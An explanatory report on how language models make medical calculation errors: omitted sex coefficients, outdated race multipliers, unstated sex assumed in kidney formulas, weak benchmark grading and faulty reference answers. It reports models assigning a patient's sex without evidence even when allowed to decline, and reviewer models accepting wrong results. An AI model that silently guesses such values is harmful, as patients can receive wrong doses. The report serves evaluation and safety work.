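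Another failure in that paper came from software that standardised drug names. It matched "cortisone" inside "hydrocortisone" and so used the wrong drug. A program that searches a record for "male" would likewise find it inside "female".

The usual way of coding these formulas also assumes a default sex and race. A correct MDRD program of the kind printed in *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* multiplies by 0.742 if the patient's sex is exactly "Female", and by 1 otherwise. If the sex field is blank or contains "F" or "woman", the program uses 1 and gives a woman a result 35% too high. The race term works the same way, with 1.212 for "Black" and 1 for anything else. If both sex and race are missing, the program therefore treats the patient as a non-Black man, without a warning.

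A model can mix male and female constants in one calculation. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues describe a Cockcroft–Gault case about a woman who weighs 61.0 kg and has a body mass index of 25.2, just inside the overweight range, for which MedCalc-Bench uses adjusted weight. The model was given the formula, and its program applied the 0.85 factor for women but used an ideal weight of 52.8 kg. Her weight and body mass index imply a height of about 155.5 cm, for which the usual formula gives an ideal weight of about 48 kg for a woman and 52.8 kg for a man.

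The program's answer, 41 mL/min, still counted as correct. Her adjusted weight is about 53 kg, so the errors from using the male constant and the wrong weight almost exactly cancelled out.

### Demographic adjustment failure

In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) counted these errors and called them demographic adjustment failures. They define one as an answer that omits a required multiplier for sex, race, body surface area, pregnancy or age, or applies it to the wrong group. Their example is leaving the 0.85 multiplier for women out of the Cockcroft–Gault equation.

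They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, on 940 MedCalc-Bench cases under several set-ups. In the basic one, the model wrote out its reasoning step by step. In the code set-up it wrote a program, and a computer ran it. In the retrieval set-up, software looked up the matching formula in a library and added it to the prompt. Another model, DeepSeek's reasoning model, then checked each answer for eight kinds of error, three of which appear here:

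| Set-up | Demographic adjustment failures | Formula errors | Arithmetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 148 | 757 | 426 |
| Code alone | 93 | 776 | 91 |
| Formula retrieval alone | 44 | 211 | 318 |
| Retrieval and code | 43 | 170 | 74 |
| One worked example | 44 | 295 | 455 |
| Repeated self-correction | 29 | 818 | 101 |

Poor arithmetic does not seem to be the main reason models drop demographic terms. Code cut arithmetic errors by 79% but demographic failures by only 37%, while retrieval cut demographic failures by 70% and arithmetic errors by only 25%. Once the model had the formula, adding code made almost no difference to the number of demographic failures (44 against 43). Code only carries out the formula it is given, so it does not restore a missing 0.85 factor.

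The worked-example row supports this reading. The example came from the same calculator as the test case, so it showed the model which terms to use. Demographic failures fell to 44, even though arithmetic errors rose slightly.

It is less clear why code alone helped. Writing a program means naming each variable, which may have led the model to include a coefficient for sex. The 43 failures that remained with both aids presumably came from the model misreading the patient or using the wrong group's value, or from mistakes by the judge.

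With self-correction, in which the model criticised and revised its own answers, demographic failures fell to 29, the lowest count in the table. But formula errors rose to 818, and fewer than 7% of the answers were right. The demographic count has to be read alongside the other results, because an answer that uses the wrong formula may have no demographic term to get wrong.

Several other features of the study limit what the counts can show:

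- One answer can have several errors. The judge attached 2,460 labels to the 940 step-by-step answers, so the 148 is not a share of wrong answers.
- The categories overlap. Wang and colleagues' definition of a formula error includes omitting a coefficient, so a forgotten 0.85 could count as a formula error, a demographic failure or both.
- The demographic category is broad. The judge's instructions also covered weight class, and they treated race like any other adjustment, so a model could in principle be marked down for omitting a withdrawn race factor.
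- Nobody checked the demographic labels separately. Medical experts reviewed 46 answers, and their agreement with the judge ranged from 73% to 90% on the six error types that Wang and colleagues report. Demographic failure is not among the six.

The 148 failures are 16% of the 940 cases. Many of the calculators have no demographic term, so the failure rate among cases that needed an adjustment must be higher, but Wang and colleagues do not report that rate. They saw a similar overall pattern of errors in three other models, GPT-4o mini and two small versions of Qwen3.

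### Newer models

All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, and nobody appears to have published the same counts for a current one. The closest evidence comes from radiotherapy, where *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on medical physics calculations, including how long to run a treatment beam. Some of these calculations need a correction for the patient's distance from the radiation source. The questions do not mention the correction because a physicist should know to apply it, just as a pharmacist should know to apply the 0.85.

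Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the correction in 19 of 20 such calculations, and in 14 of 20 when set to reason for longer. The four best models scored between 99.3% and 100% on all the calculations. The correction changes the result by about 3% in a typical case, far less than a sex term, and it appears in far fewer textbooks than the Cockcroft–Gault equation. Sonnet's failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how often it would omit the 0.85 factor in that equation. The result shows that a recent model can leave out the same unstated factor almost every time, although the best models rarely do.

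A model that applies a correction in its own calculations may still not notice when someone else leaves it out. Nusrat showed models 20 calculations in which a colleague had left out the distance correction. GPT-6 Luna had applied it in 17 of its own 20 calculations but was one of three models that accepted between 16 and 18 of the 20 faulty ones. Claude Opus 5.5 had applied it in all 20 of its own but accepted six of 20 wrong results when it saw only the final number. Having a second model review a calculation is therefore not a dependable way to catch a missing sex term either.

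### Withdrawn race factors

*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of the opposite error. The researchers asked four chatbots (ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude) nine questions, five times each. Two doctors read every answer and marked those that contained discredited ideas about race.

When asked "How do I calculate eGFR?", both OpenAI models sometimes recommended using race, although the question did not mention it and the kidney societies had advised against it two years earlier. For lung capacity, answers mentioned race only if the question specified a Black patient. In one such answer, GPT-4 gave normal values for Black people as 10–15% lower than for white people. Bard's response depended on whether the question said "calculate" or "estimate". Several answers contained invented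 equations.

Omiye and colleagues also rejected the models' claim that Black people have more muscle and therefore more creatinine. That judgment is too strong, because muscle explains part of the difference in creatinine in the CRIC data. The models' explanation was incomplete, but their advice to use the race coefficient was plainly out of date.

Five runs per question can show that a model sometimes gives a race-based answer but not how often. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured the effect on the numbers. They invented 20,000 patients with random combinations of age, sex, creatinine and race (Black or white) and asked three models to estimate each one's GFR. They then fitted an equation of the same form as CKD-EPI to the answers, which gave the race multiplier implied by each model's estimates:

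| Source of the estimates | Multiplier for Black patients |
|---|---|
| CKD-EPI 2021 | None |
| CKD-EPI 2009 | 1.159 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

GPT-4's multiplier almost matches the withdrawn coefficient. Claude's is larger than any that laboratories used, and would raise a Black patient's eGFR from 52 to 64, out of the range for chronic kidney disease. Gemini's estimates were nearly free of the adjustment, so the error was not inevitable in models of that generation. A fourth experiment, on lung function, also found race adjustments.

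The models were probably not working through a formula. Their estimates clustered around particular values, and GPT-4's averaged 112, compared with 93 for CKD-EPI 2021. Race can explain only part of that difference, because half of the invented patients were white. The race effect is harder to catch here than in the 2023 test, because a doctor can object to the words "use the race coefficient" but can't tell from a bare figure of 64 that race affected it.

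Han and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 or earlier. No comparable retest of current models seems to exist, so it is unknown whether they still adjust for race. Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) argue in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* that removing race from a model is not enough, because historically biased data continue to influence it. For a language model, those data still include decades of papers and textbooks that present the race coefficient as correct.

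### Assumed sex

If a note does not give the patient's sex, a model can ask, calculate both values or guess. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, studied the guesses. They wrote 50 case descriptions across 44 specialties in which the patient's sex was irrelevant to the initial diagnosis, and removed every reference to it. Four models then had to label each patient male or female, ten times per case at each of three settings for randomness. At the middle setting:

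| Model | Labelled female when it had to choose | Declined to choose when allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 80% |

The first column is weak evidence of a harmful tendency, because the instructions forced the models to guess. The second is more worrying because DeepSeek could have declined but still assigned a sex 42% of the time, with nothing in the case to support it.

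The models' guesses about patients' sex followed medical stereotypes. All four models labelled every psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology patient female and every cardiology and urology patient male. With 50 cases spread over 44 specialties, each of these results depends on one or two cases, though chance is a less likely explanation because all four models agreed.

Tsintsiper and colleagues also gave the models male and female versions of each case and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. In 58% to 78% of the pairs, depending on the model, at least one diagnosis appeared on only one list. Some of that is probably ordinary variation between runs, since the lists diverged more as the randomness setting rose. The experiment did not compare two lists for the same sex, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to sex.

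None of these tasks involved a formula, and apparently nobody has measured how often a model guesses a patient's sex to finish a calculation. The resulting error is easier to work out, because a wrong guess has the same effect as using the male constants for a woman.

### One failure from note to dose

Suppose a doctor gives a model this invented note and asks for the daily dose of rivaroxaban, the blood thinner from the earlier example:

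> 72-year-old retired teacher with new atrial fibrillation. Lives alone and manages her own medicines. Weight 54 kg, height 160 cm. Creatinine 1.0 mg/dL.

The American label bases the dose on Cockcroft–Gault clearance, with 20 mg for clearance above 50 mL/min and 15 mg for clearance of 50 mL/min or below. The word "her" is the only indication of the patient's sex.

| Step | Correct working | Working with the term missing |
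|---|---|---|
| Choose the formula | Cockcroft–Gault | Cockcroft–Gault |
| Recall its terms | (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), × 0.85 for women | (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine) |
| Read the note | 72 years, 54 kg, 1.0 mg/dL, female | 72 years, 54 kg, 1.0 mg/dL |
| Do the arithmetic | 68 × 54 ÷ 72 × 0.85 = 43 mL/min | 68 × 54 ÷ 72 = 51 mL/min |
| Apply the label | 15 mg | 20 mg |

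The only mistake is in the second row. The formula in the right-hand column has no term for sex, so nothing prompts the model to look for it in the note. The arithmetic is correct, and a program running the same formula would also return 51. The patient would get a third more of a drug whose main danger is bleeding.

A model that remembered the 0.85 factor but took this patient for a man would also get 51 mL/min and arrive at the same dose. This could happen if the word "her" were missing and the model guessed the patient's sex. The patient has a heart condition, and all four models in Tsintsiper and colleagues' study labelled their cardiology patients male.

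If the model instead used CKD-EPI 2021 with all the correct female constants, it would get 60 mL/min per 1.73 m², or 54 mL/min for her body size, and again recommend 20 mg. Some pharmacists would defend using that equation, but the label's cut-off is based on a different one.

*MedCalc-R1* (2026) includes an answer in which a model correctly applies the sex coefficient in the Cockcroft–Gault equation. The patient is a 59-year-old woman who weighs 44 kg and has a creatinine of 4.2 mg/dL. The model writes out the equation with both values of the coefficient, 1 for men and 0.85 for women. It then notes that the patient is female, selects 0.85 and gets the correct clearance of 10 mL/min.

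## Why tests of medical calculation can miss these errors

Most published scores for language models on medical calculation come from MedCalc-Bench. Its grading catches large mistakes, such as a missing 0.85 factor, but misses smaller ones. Some of its reference answers also contain demographic errors.

### How MedCalc-Bench works

*MEDCALC-BENCH* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 55 calculators that MDCalc lists as popular. Of these, 36 are equations, such as Cockcroft–Gault, and 19 add up points, such as CHA2DS2-VASc. The test has 1,047 cases, about 20 for each calculator. In each case, the model must use a patient note to work out one result.

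The researchers used older language models for much of the work of preparing the test cases. GPT-3.5 searched more than 180,000 public patient notes for suitable ones, and GPT-4 extracted the values, which medical professionals then checked. For 21 calculators the search found no usable note, so the researchers filled in templates or asked clinicians to write notes. A separate program for each calculator then computed the reference answers, so one wrong constant in a program can make the answers wrong in every case for that calculator.

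Only the final answer counts. Point scores and dates must match the reference exactly, and other results must fall within 5% of it.

### Scores since 2024

GPT-4 did best of the eight models in the original study, getting 37.9% of the cases right when it reasoned step by step and 50.9% when it was also given a worked example. Krohn-Grimberghe collected later results, while Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) ran several models themselves in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*.

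| Model | Set-up | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | One worked example | Original | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Question alone | "Verified" | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Long reasoning and Python | Not stated | 61.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Long reasoning and Python | Original | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Long reasoning and Python | 1.2 | 80.5% |
| Four frontier models, February 2026 | Web search and Python | Original, 887 cases | 62.5% to 69.4% |

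The version of the test affects scores more than most changes of model do. The benchmark's developers released versions 1.1 and 1.2 in November 2025 and the "Verified" version in December. Ye and colleagues estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the test cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 18 points from switching to version 1.2, more than its lead over GPT-4 on the original version.

None of these models is among the leading ones of late 2026, and scores are already near the maximum. Krohn-Grimberghe gave a mid-range model the formulas, then passed its 198 failures on the Verified version to GPT-5.2-Thinking, which solved 140 of them. If the stronger model could also solve everything the weaker one did, it would score about 95%. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 of the remaining 58 cases to faulty reference answers or grading and called another ten ambiguous. At that level, mistakes in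 the benchmark account for a large part of the gap to a perfect score.

### What the 5% tolerance hides

For the 60-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL, the CKD-EPI 2021 result is 51.8, so a grader using the 5% rule accepts any answer from 49.2 to 54.4. The table applies the same rule to several errors, using this patient unless a row lists a different one.

| Error | Correct value | Value with the error | Difference | Mark |
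|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKD-EPI 2021 without the 1.012 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 1.2% too low | Right |
| GFR left indexed, patient with a BSA of 1.8 m² | 53.9 | 51.8 | 3.9% too low | Right |
| GFR left indexed, her own BSA of 1.63 m² | 48.9 | 51.8 | 5.9% too high | Wrong |
| CKD-EPI 2009 instead of 2021, no race coefficient, aged 50 | 55.1 | 52.6 | 4.5% too low | Right |
| CKD-EPI 2009 with the race coefficient | 51.8 | 56.9 | 9.8% too high | Wrong |
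| Cockcroft–Gault without the 0.85 | 47.2 | 55.6 | 18% too high | Wrong |
| CKD-EPI 2021 with all male constants | 51.8 | 69.2 | 34% too high | Wrong |

Answers with large sex errors correctly fail. Using all the male constants for a woman, for example, raises her CKD-EPI 2021 result by at least 6.6% at any creatinine level, so that answer never passes.

A model that leaves out the 1.012 factor still passes, and the error hardly matters to the patient. Forgetting to de-index GFR, or convert it to the patient's own size, is more worrying because the size of the error depends on the patient's BSA. A model that never does this passes whenever BSA is between 1.65 and 1.82 m², so a test made up of average-sized patients would not catch the error. The same model would underdose a large patient on carboplatin by a fifth. MedCalc-Bench would not catch this error at all, since its only two dosage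 calculators convert opioid and steroid doses.

A percentage rule also doesn't account for treatment thresholds. If a patient's correct Cockcroft–Gault clearance is 49 mL/min, an answer of 51 is within 5%, but it raises the rivaroxaban dose from 15 mg to 20 mg. In the MELD 3.0 liver score, a one-point error is within 5% of any correct score of 20 or more. The score adds 1.33 points for women, which usually comes to one point after rounding, so a model could omit this adjustment for many of the sickest women and still pass.

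Two errors can also cancel, as they did in the Cockcroft–Gault program that used a man's ideal weight for a woman.

### Errors in the reference answers

Krohn-Grimberghe compared each calculator's program with its published source and reported more than 20 errors, including "CKD-EPI 2021 male coefficient (0.7 → 0.9)". The entry does not name the coefficient, but in the formula on the National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)* page, 0.9 appears only as κ for men. The program therefore probably divided men's creatinine by 0.7, the value for women.

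If it did, the reference answer for a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.2 would be 51, when the correct answer is 69. A model that calculated 69 would be marked wrong, while one that treated him as a woman would get 52 and be marked right. Every man's reference answer would be at least 7% too low, so no correct answer for a man could pass.

It is unclear whether this fault reached the published answers. Krohn-Grimberghe says that several of the errors did, but the examples given involve other calculators. Wang and colleagues had clinicians review the original data, and none of the 108 cases removed used CKD-EPI. Either the reviewers missed the problem or the published answers did not contain it.

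The Caprini score, which estimates the risk of blood clots, is a clearer case. The benchmark's program gave every woman one point for her sex, but the validated score gives that point only for pregnancy and certain other obstetric conditions. Point scores must match exactly, so for women without one of those conditions, models were marked wrong if they followed the validated rule and right if they added a point for sex. Wang and colleagues dropped all the Caprini cases. They also dropped 46 cases with negative answers because the upper and lower limits were swapped, so no answer could be marked correct.

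The MDRD cases raise a different problem. Khandekar and colleagues describe that calculator as using the patient's gender and race as coefficients. If a model leaves out the withdrawn race coefficient of 1.212 for a Black patient, its answer is 17% below a reference that includes it, and the model fails. The test then rewards models for applying a race term that their users should not want, although one could defend the reference because the question asks for MDRD by name.

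### The physician-led relabelling

Ye and colleagues, a Stanford team with three physicians, tried to estimate how many of the original test answers are wrong. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each case five times from the note and the question, with web search and a Python tool but without seeing the original answer. They generally kept a new answer only if at least four of the five runs agreed, which left 887 new answers.

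Of those, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%. In another 66, Gemini marked the note as insufficient to support an answer. Together, these are 27% of the 1,047 test cases. In one, GPT-4 had entered a haemoglobin of 17.1 g/dL as the patient's albumin, a level that is not possible in a living person.

The physicians then recalculated 50 of the cases with the largest disagreements, most of them without seeing either answer. Gemini's answers matched theirs in 37 cases, and the benchmark's original answers matched in ten. The researchers picked these cases for their disagreement, so the one-fifth match rate for the original answers doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Only one physician judged each case, so the comparison also doesn't show how often physicians would differ from one another.

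For point scores below 20, the comparison counted two answers as agreeing if they were within one point, so the extra Caprini point for women or a missing female point in CHA2DS2-VASc would not count as an error.

The four models from February 2026 scored 16 to 23 points higher when graded against the new answers. The new scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers left out the 160 cases on which Gemini's runs disagreed, and those are likely to be the hardest.

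### Models trained on the wrong answers

Developers also train models on MedCalc-Bench, and those models learn from any wrong reference answers. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on the same 4,593 cases. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching Gemini's.

| Test | Trained on original answers | Trained on new answers |
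|---|---|---|
| 50 cases answered by physicians | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 test cases, graded against the new answers | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Both copies had started at 28% on the physicians' cases. The 13.5-point gap there is real, but it is weak evidence about ordinary cases because these were the cases where the two sets of answers disagreed most. The second row favours the copy that learned from answers of the same kind. The advantage shrank to about one point on medical exam questions and two later versions of the benchmark.

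Ye and colleagues did not separate demographic errors from the rest, but training could teach a model to make them. The training answers came from the same kind of scripted pipeline as the test answers. If the Caprini program gave every woman in the training set a point, a model would be rewarded each time it did the same, and would learn a sex term that the real score does not have.

### Step-by-step grading

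Wang and colleagues replaced the single check with four. They used DeepSeek's chat model to grade the formula, the values taken from the note, the arithmetic and the final answer, and counted a case as correct only if all four passed. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%, so about three in ten of the answers that the old grading accepted had failed at least one check.

In one case, the old grading accepted a wrong value for a patient's sodium level adjusted for high blood sugar. The model used the wrong multiplier and left out a subtraction, so it got 135.4 instead of 137.2. The 5% tolerance applies to the whole sodium level, not to the adjustment, so the grading accepted anything from 130.4 to 144.1. A model that returned the measured sodium with no adjustment would have passed for any blood sugar up to about 380 mg/dL.

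Some of the fall in accuracy may come from the judge's errors rather than GPT-4o's. Across 46 answers, the judge's verdicts matched those of medical experts on 90% of the formula checks but only 78% of the checks on extracted values. A case must pass every check, so one mistaken rejection fails it.

The formula check has a gap exactly where the sex term sits. Its instructions say that if the reference lists several valid versions of a formula, such as male and female or different ethnicities, an answer is correct if it properly applies "ANY one of those variants". Suppose a model reads that the 60-year-old patient is a woman but then uses the male constants:

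| Check | What the judge sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | The male version of CKD-EPI 2021, which the reference lists | Pass |
| Extracted values | Age 60, female, creatinine 1.2 | Pass |
| Arithmetic | 142 × (1.2 ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^60 = 69 | Pass |
| Final answer | 69 against a reference of 52 | Fail |

The arithmetic check can't catch the error because its judge is instructed to ignore whether the formula suits the patient. The model's answer is still marked wrong, but only because of the final result, as under the old grading. The record then shows a correct formula and a wrong result, so a developer would look for the problem in the wrong place. By the same rule, an MDRD answer that applied the race coefficient to a white patient would pass the formula check.

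Smaller errors may get through all four. Wang and colleagues say they allow a difference of only 0.005 when an answer has two decimal places, which would catch a missing factor of 1.012. But the judge's instructions for the final answer are to accept rounding to the nearest whole number and "reasonable computational deviations", so it might or might not accept 51.2 in place of 51.8. The Cockcroft–Gault answer with the man's ideal weight could also pass, since each part of its formula is a listed variant and the final number is right.

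Wang and colleagues' separate count of error types does include a category for demographic adjustments, but it plays no part in the score.

### Tests that would catch a missing term

The simplest fix is to give the formula judge the patient's details and a reference that contains only the version of the formula that applies to that patient. If the model writes its calculation as code, a program could compare the constants directly, without a judge.

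Paired cases would go further. The tester writes each note twice, changing only the patient's sex or race, and compares the two answers. For a 60-year-old who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 1.2, the pairs should look like this:

| Equation | Change in the note | First answer | Second answer | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockcroft–Gault, actual weight | Man to woman | 56 | 47 | 0.85 |
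| MDRD, no race coefficient | Man to woman | 62 | 46 | 0.74 |
| CKD-EPI 2021 | Man to woman | 69 | 52 | 0.75 |
| CKD-EPI 2021 | White woman to Black woman | 52 | 52 | 1.00 |

A model that ignores sex gives a ratio of 1 in the first three rows, and one that still uses the old race coefficient gives a ratio other than 1 in the last. Because the test uses only the ratio, a wrong constant in the benchmark's reference answers cannot distort it. Han and colleagues' race multipliers use much the same idea. The tester should also run each note several times to separate the effect of sex from ordinary variation between runs. Detecting a missing age term requires pairs that differ in age.

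Evaluators should report accuracy on the cases that need a demographic term separately from overall accuracy. Cockcroft–Gault, MDRD and CKD-EPI 2021 together supply about 60 of the 1,047 cases. If half of those patients are women, a model that always left out the sex term would lose only about 3 points of overall accuracy, so it could still score 95% while getting every woman's kidney function wrong.

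A good test also needs notes that omit the patient's sex. The original benchmark expects a number for every case, so a model that guesses the sex will be right about half the time and lose no marks for guessing. Ye and colleagues credit a model for answering "unknown" when a note lacks a value it needs. When the sex is missing, a tester could also accept both results, labeled by sex, or a question to the doctor.

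## Calculator tools, safety checks and legal duties

Many of these errors begin when a language model has to remember a formula. Developers can supply the formula in the prompt, or write it once as an ordinary program and have the model read the patient's note and pass on the values. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (2026) states that "validated tools should compute, whereas language models should route, explain, and contextualize". Validation matters because a fixed program repeats its mistakes for every patient.

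### Supplying the formula or the calculator

The simplest remedy is to put the formula in the prompt, which Krohn-Grimberghe calls open-book prompting. When the prompt included each calculator's formula, units and scoring rules, the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5% on 1,100 MedCalc-Bench cases. Adding instructions on how to work through a case raised its accuracy only to 82.0%. A related model, GLM-4.7, rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a quarter of the cases. GLM-4.6V could run Python code in all conditions and may have used it for some of the arithmetic, which would explain why it started so much higher than GLM-4.7.

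The formulas came from the benchmark's own programs, which contained the errors Krohn-Grimberghe had found, including what seems to be a constant for women in the men's kidney equation. A model that follows a wrong formula exactly will give wrong results for every patient the formula applies to.

In *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, Goodell, Chu and colleagues (2025) report that ChatGPT on its own was wrong in a third of trials across 48 calculation tasks. In 10,000 further trials, they compared three aids: reference text the model could look up, a tool for running code, and a calculator written for each task. The calculators helped most, reducing wrong answers from 88% to 16% for models based on Meta's LLaMA and from 64% to 4.8% for OpenAI's GPT models.

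The most detailed breakdown of the remaining errors comes from an October 2026 system, described in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*. It works in four steps:

1. Software searches medical websites for the calculator's rules, and a model turns them into a list of inputs, formulas and conditions.
2. GPT-5.5 writes a program from that list.
3. The program runs on eight solved cases. If any answer is wrong, GPT-5.5 sees the error and revises the program, up to four times.
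4. For each new patient, a small model, Qwen3-8B, extracts the values from the note, and the stored program calculates the answer.

The system got 86.7% of 1,100 cases right. The same small model got 62.7% when it saw a worked example and did everything itself. The developers also tested programs that GPT-5.5 wrote without the search or the repairs:

| How GPT-5.5 wrote the programs | Correct when given the right inputs | Correct when Qwen3-8B read the note |
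|---|---|---|
| Directly, without search or repair | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| With search and repair | 94.9% | 86.7% |

None of the programs in either row crashed, so nothing signaled that a quarter of the answers from the directly written ones were wrong. Running code does not guarantee that the model used the right formula.

The full system gave 146 wrong answers, 80 from misreading the note and 66 from errors in the program or the format of its answer. Qwen3-8B extracted 97.5% of individual values correctly, but a calculator in this set needs six values on average, and one wrong value can make the result wrong.

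The eight test cases can miss errors in demographic terms. If half the patients are women, eight random cases will almost always include both sexes, so a missing sex term should show up. But if a rule applies to only one patient in twenty, such as an adjustment for dialysis, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of the eight cases will test it (0.95⁸ = 0.66). The developers acknowledge that eight checks may not cover every branch of a formula. They tested the system only on new patients for the same 55 calculators, and not in a clinic.

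A stronger model may score well without such a system. The paper cites an outside result of 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with only a Python tool. But the stored program always gives the same answer for the same inputs, a pharmacist can inspect it once, and the small model that reads the notes can run on a hospital's own computers.

Language models can now produce calculators in bulk. *AgentMD* (2025) describes a system that turned the abstracts of medical papers into more than 2,000 calculators. A sample of 100 passed 91.6% of their tests, so a hospital would still have to find the faulty ones. In *LABFACTORY*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 build a complete system with 55 calculators in about 12 hours. An automated judge marked 94.5% of the system's answers to 1,100 notes correct, and a strict text comparison accepted 87.6%. The 94.5% figure is probably too high, because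 Wu and colleagues reported only builds that had beaten a target score, and the builder had access to public data that might overlap with the test.

### Agents that must find the calculator themselves

In all of those tests except part of Wu and colleagues' work, the question named the calculation or the researchers had already matched a tool to it. A doctor is more likely to ask whether a patient needs a blood thinner. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 118 tasks of that kind. The model had to decide which calculators applied, query a hospital database for the patient's details, and do the calculations. It could search the web and run Python.

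Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 23 models the study compared. On average it picked 67% of the calculators that a task required and retrieved 71% of the data, but only 34% of its results were correct. Newer models would probably do better. Claude Opus 4.5 ran Python about four times per task but searched for a reference only about once in every 12 tasks, while GPT-5 searched once in every four. The models were therefore mostly relying on memory for the formula and its version, which is how calculations come to include withdrawn race coefficients or omit sex terms.

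Zhu and colleagues then trained a small model to look up a reference and run code for every calculation. Its share of correct results rose from 3% to 15%, still far behind Claude Opus 4.5. Looking up the formula does not help much if the model has chosen the wrong calculator or retrieved the wrong blood test.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *MedCalc-Pro*, separated choosing a calculator from the other steps. Their system has 77 ready-made calculators. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, it got 80% of results right when the question named the calculator, and 60% when the question gave only a clinical goal and the case needed several calculators. They reused the code of 46 MedCalc-Bench calculators, so any fault they missed in that code would carry over.

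### A lost age term: Sheffield, 2000

Fixed programs can lose a demographic term even when no language model is involved. The best-documented case involved age. From January to May 2000, the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England, gave pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results. Chozos (2009), in *An Investigation into Error Detection and Recovery in UK National Health Service*, reconstructs the events from the official 2001 inquiry report.

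The test starts with the risk for a woman's age and multiplies it by a factor that depends on her blood results. In approximate modern figures, the starting risk is about 1 in 100 at age 40 and 1 in 1,300 at age 25. If a 40-year-old's blood results halve her risk, the correct result is about 1 in 200, which is high enough at most hospitals for a doctor to offer a definitive test. If the software used an age of 25 instead, the result would be 1 in 2,600, and nobody would offer her one.

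The hospital's staff had written the software 12 years earlier, and it could not handle dates after 1999 correctly. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that the software miscalculated the mother's age. According to Chozos, 158 women at high risk were told that their risk was low. Two of them gave birth to children with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions. The newspaper reports about 150 women, four births and two abortions.

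Nurses and midwives noticed long before the laboratory did:

| Date in 2000 | Warning | What the laboratory did |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | A senior nurse at another hospital saw too few high-risk results | Nothing |
| Late January | She reported an implausibly low risk for an older woman | Asked the colleague who had tested the software for the new millennium, who said it was fine, and did not log the report |
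| Late April to mid-May | A midwife at a third hospital reported the same shortage | Did nothing at first, then began to chase an audit requested in April |
| 17 May | Staff asked for corrections to two women's dates of birth | Made one of the changes, saw that the risk stayed the same, and tried to reach the software's author |
| 24 May | – | The author logged in, and found and fixed the fault in 37 minutes |

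If the high-risk cases arrived at a steady rate, acting on the January reports would have spared about four in five of the 158 women. The inquiry blamed overconfidence in a service that had worked well for years. Staff attributed the odd results to a different mix of patients. Each wrong answer was plausible on its own, since most pregnant women are at low risk.

### A correct formula with the wrong inputs: QRISK2

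The second case, which lasted longer, involved QRISK2, a British score that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The company TPP built it into SystmOne, a records system for family doctors. The UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices confirmed that "code mapping errors" had made some scores too high and others too low (MHRA, 2016).

The formula was sound, but SystmOne filled in the calculator from the patient's record, which used different diagnosis codes from the ones QRISK2 expected. A doctor who cleared the form and typed in the same details by hand would have got the correct score. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's explanation that some codes were missing before the company added the calculator, and that errors in translating between the two sets of codes made things worse. An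 NHS England letter, reproduced in Pulse's *In full*, says that scores since 2009 might be wrong.

TPP estimated that the fault had affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. Most errors were small, but they mattered when they moved a patient across a treatment threshold. The threshold for statins was a risk of 20% until 2014 and 10% afterwards. NHS England asked doctors to start with patients who were not on a statin and whose score had risen from below 20% to above it. Nobody could work out what the correct score would have been without treatment for patients already taking a statin, because the drug had lowered their cholesterol.

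Neither the MHRA notice nor the NHS England letter lists the faulty codes, so there is no evidence that a demographic term was among them, but the same fault could easily affect one. QRISK2 uses the patient's ethnic group, and if the calculator did not recognise the code for it, it would most likely put the patient in a default category. A language model that extracts values from notes does the same job as TPP's code mapping, and a hospital has to test it in the same way.

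### Checks for a calculator in use

#### Stop when a value is missing

A program should not fill a gap in the note with a default. The October 2026 system instructs its reading model to leave a missing required value blank, but to answer "false" to any yes-or-no criterion the note does not mention. That is reasonable for a history of stroke, but if a programmer stored sex as "female: yes or no", the same instruction would record every patient of unstated sex as male.

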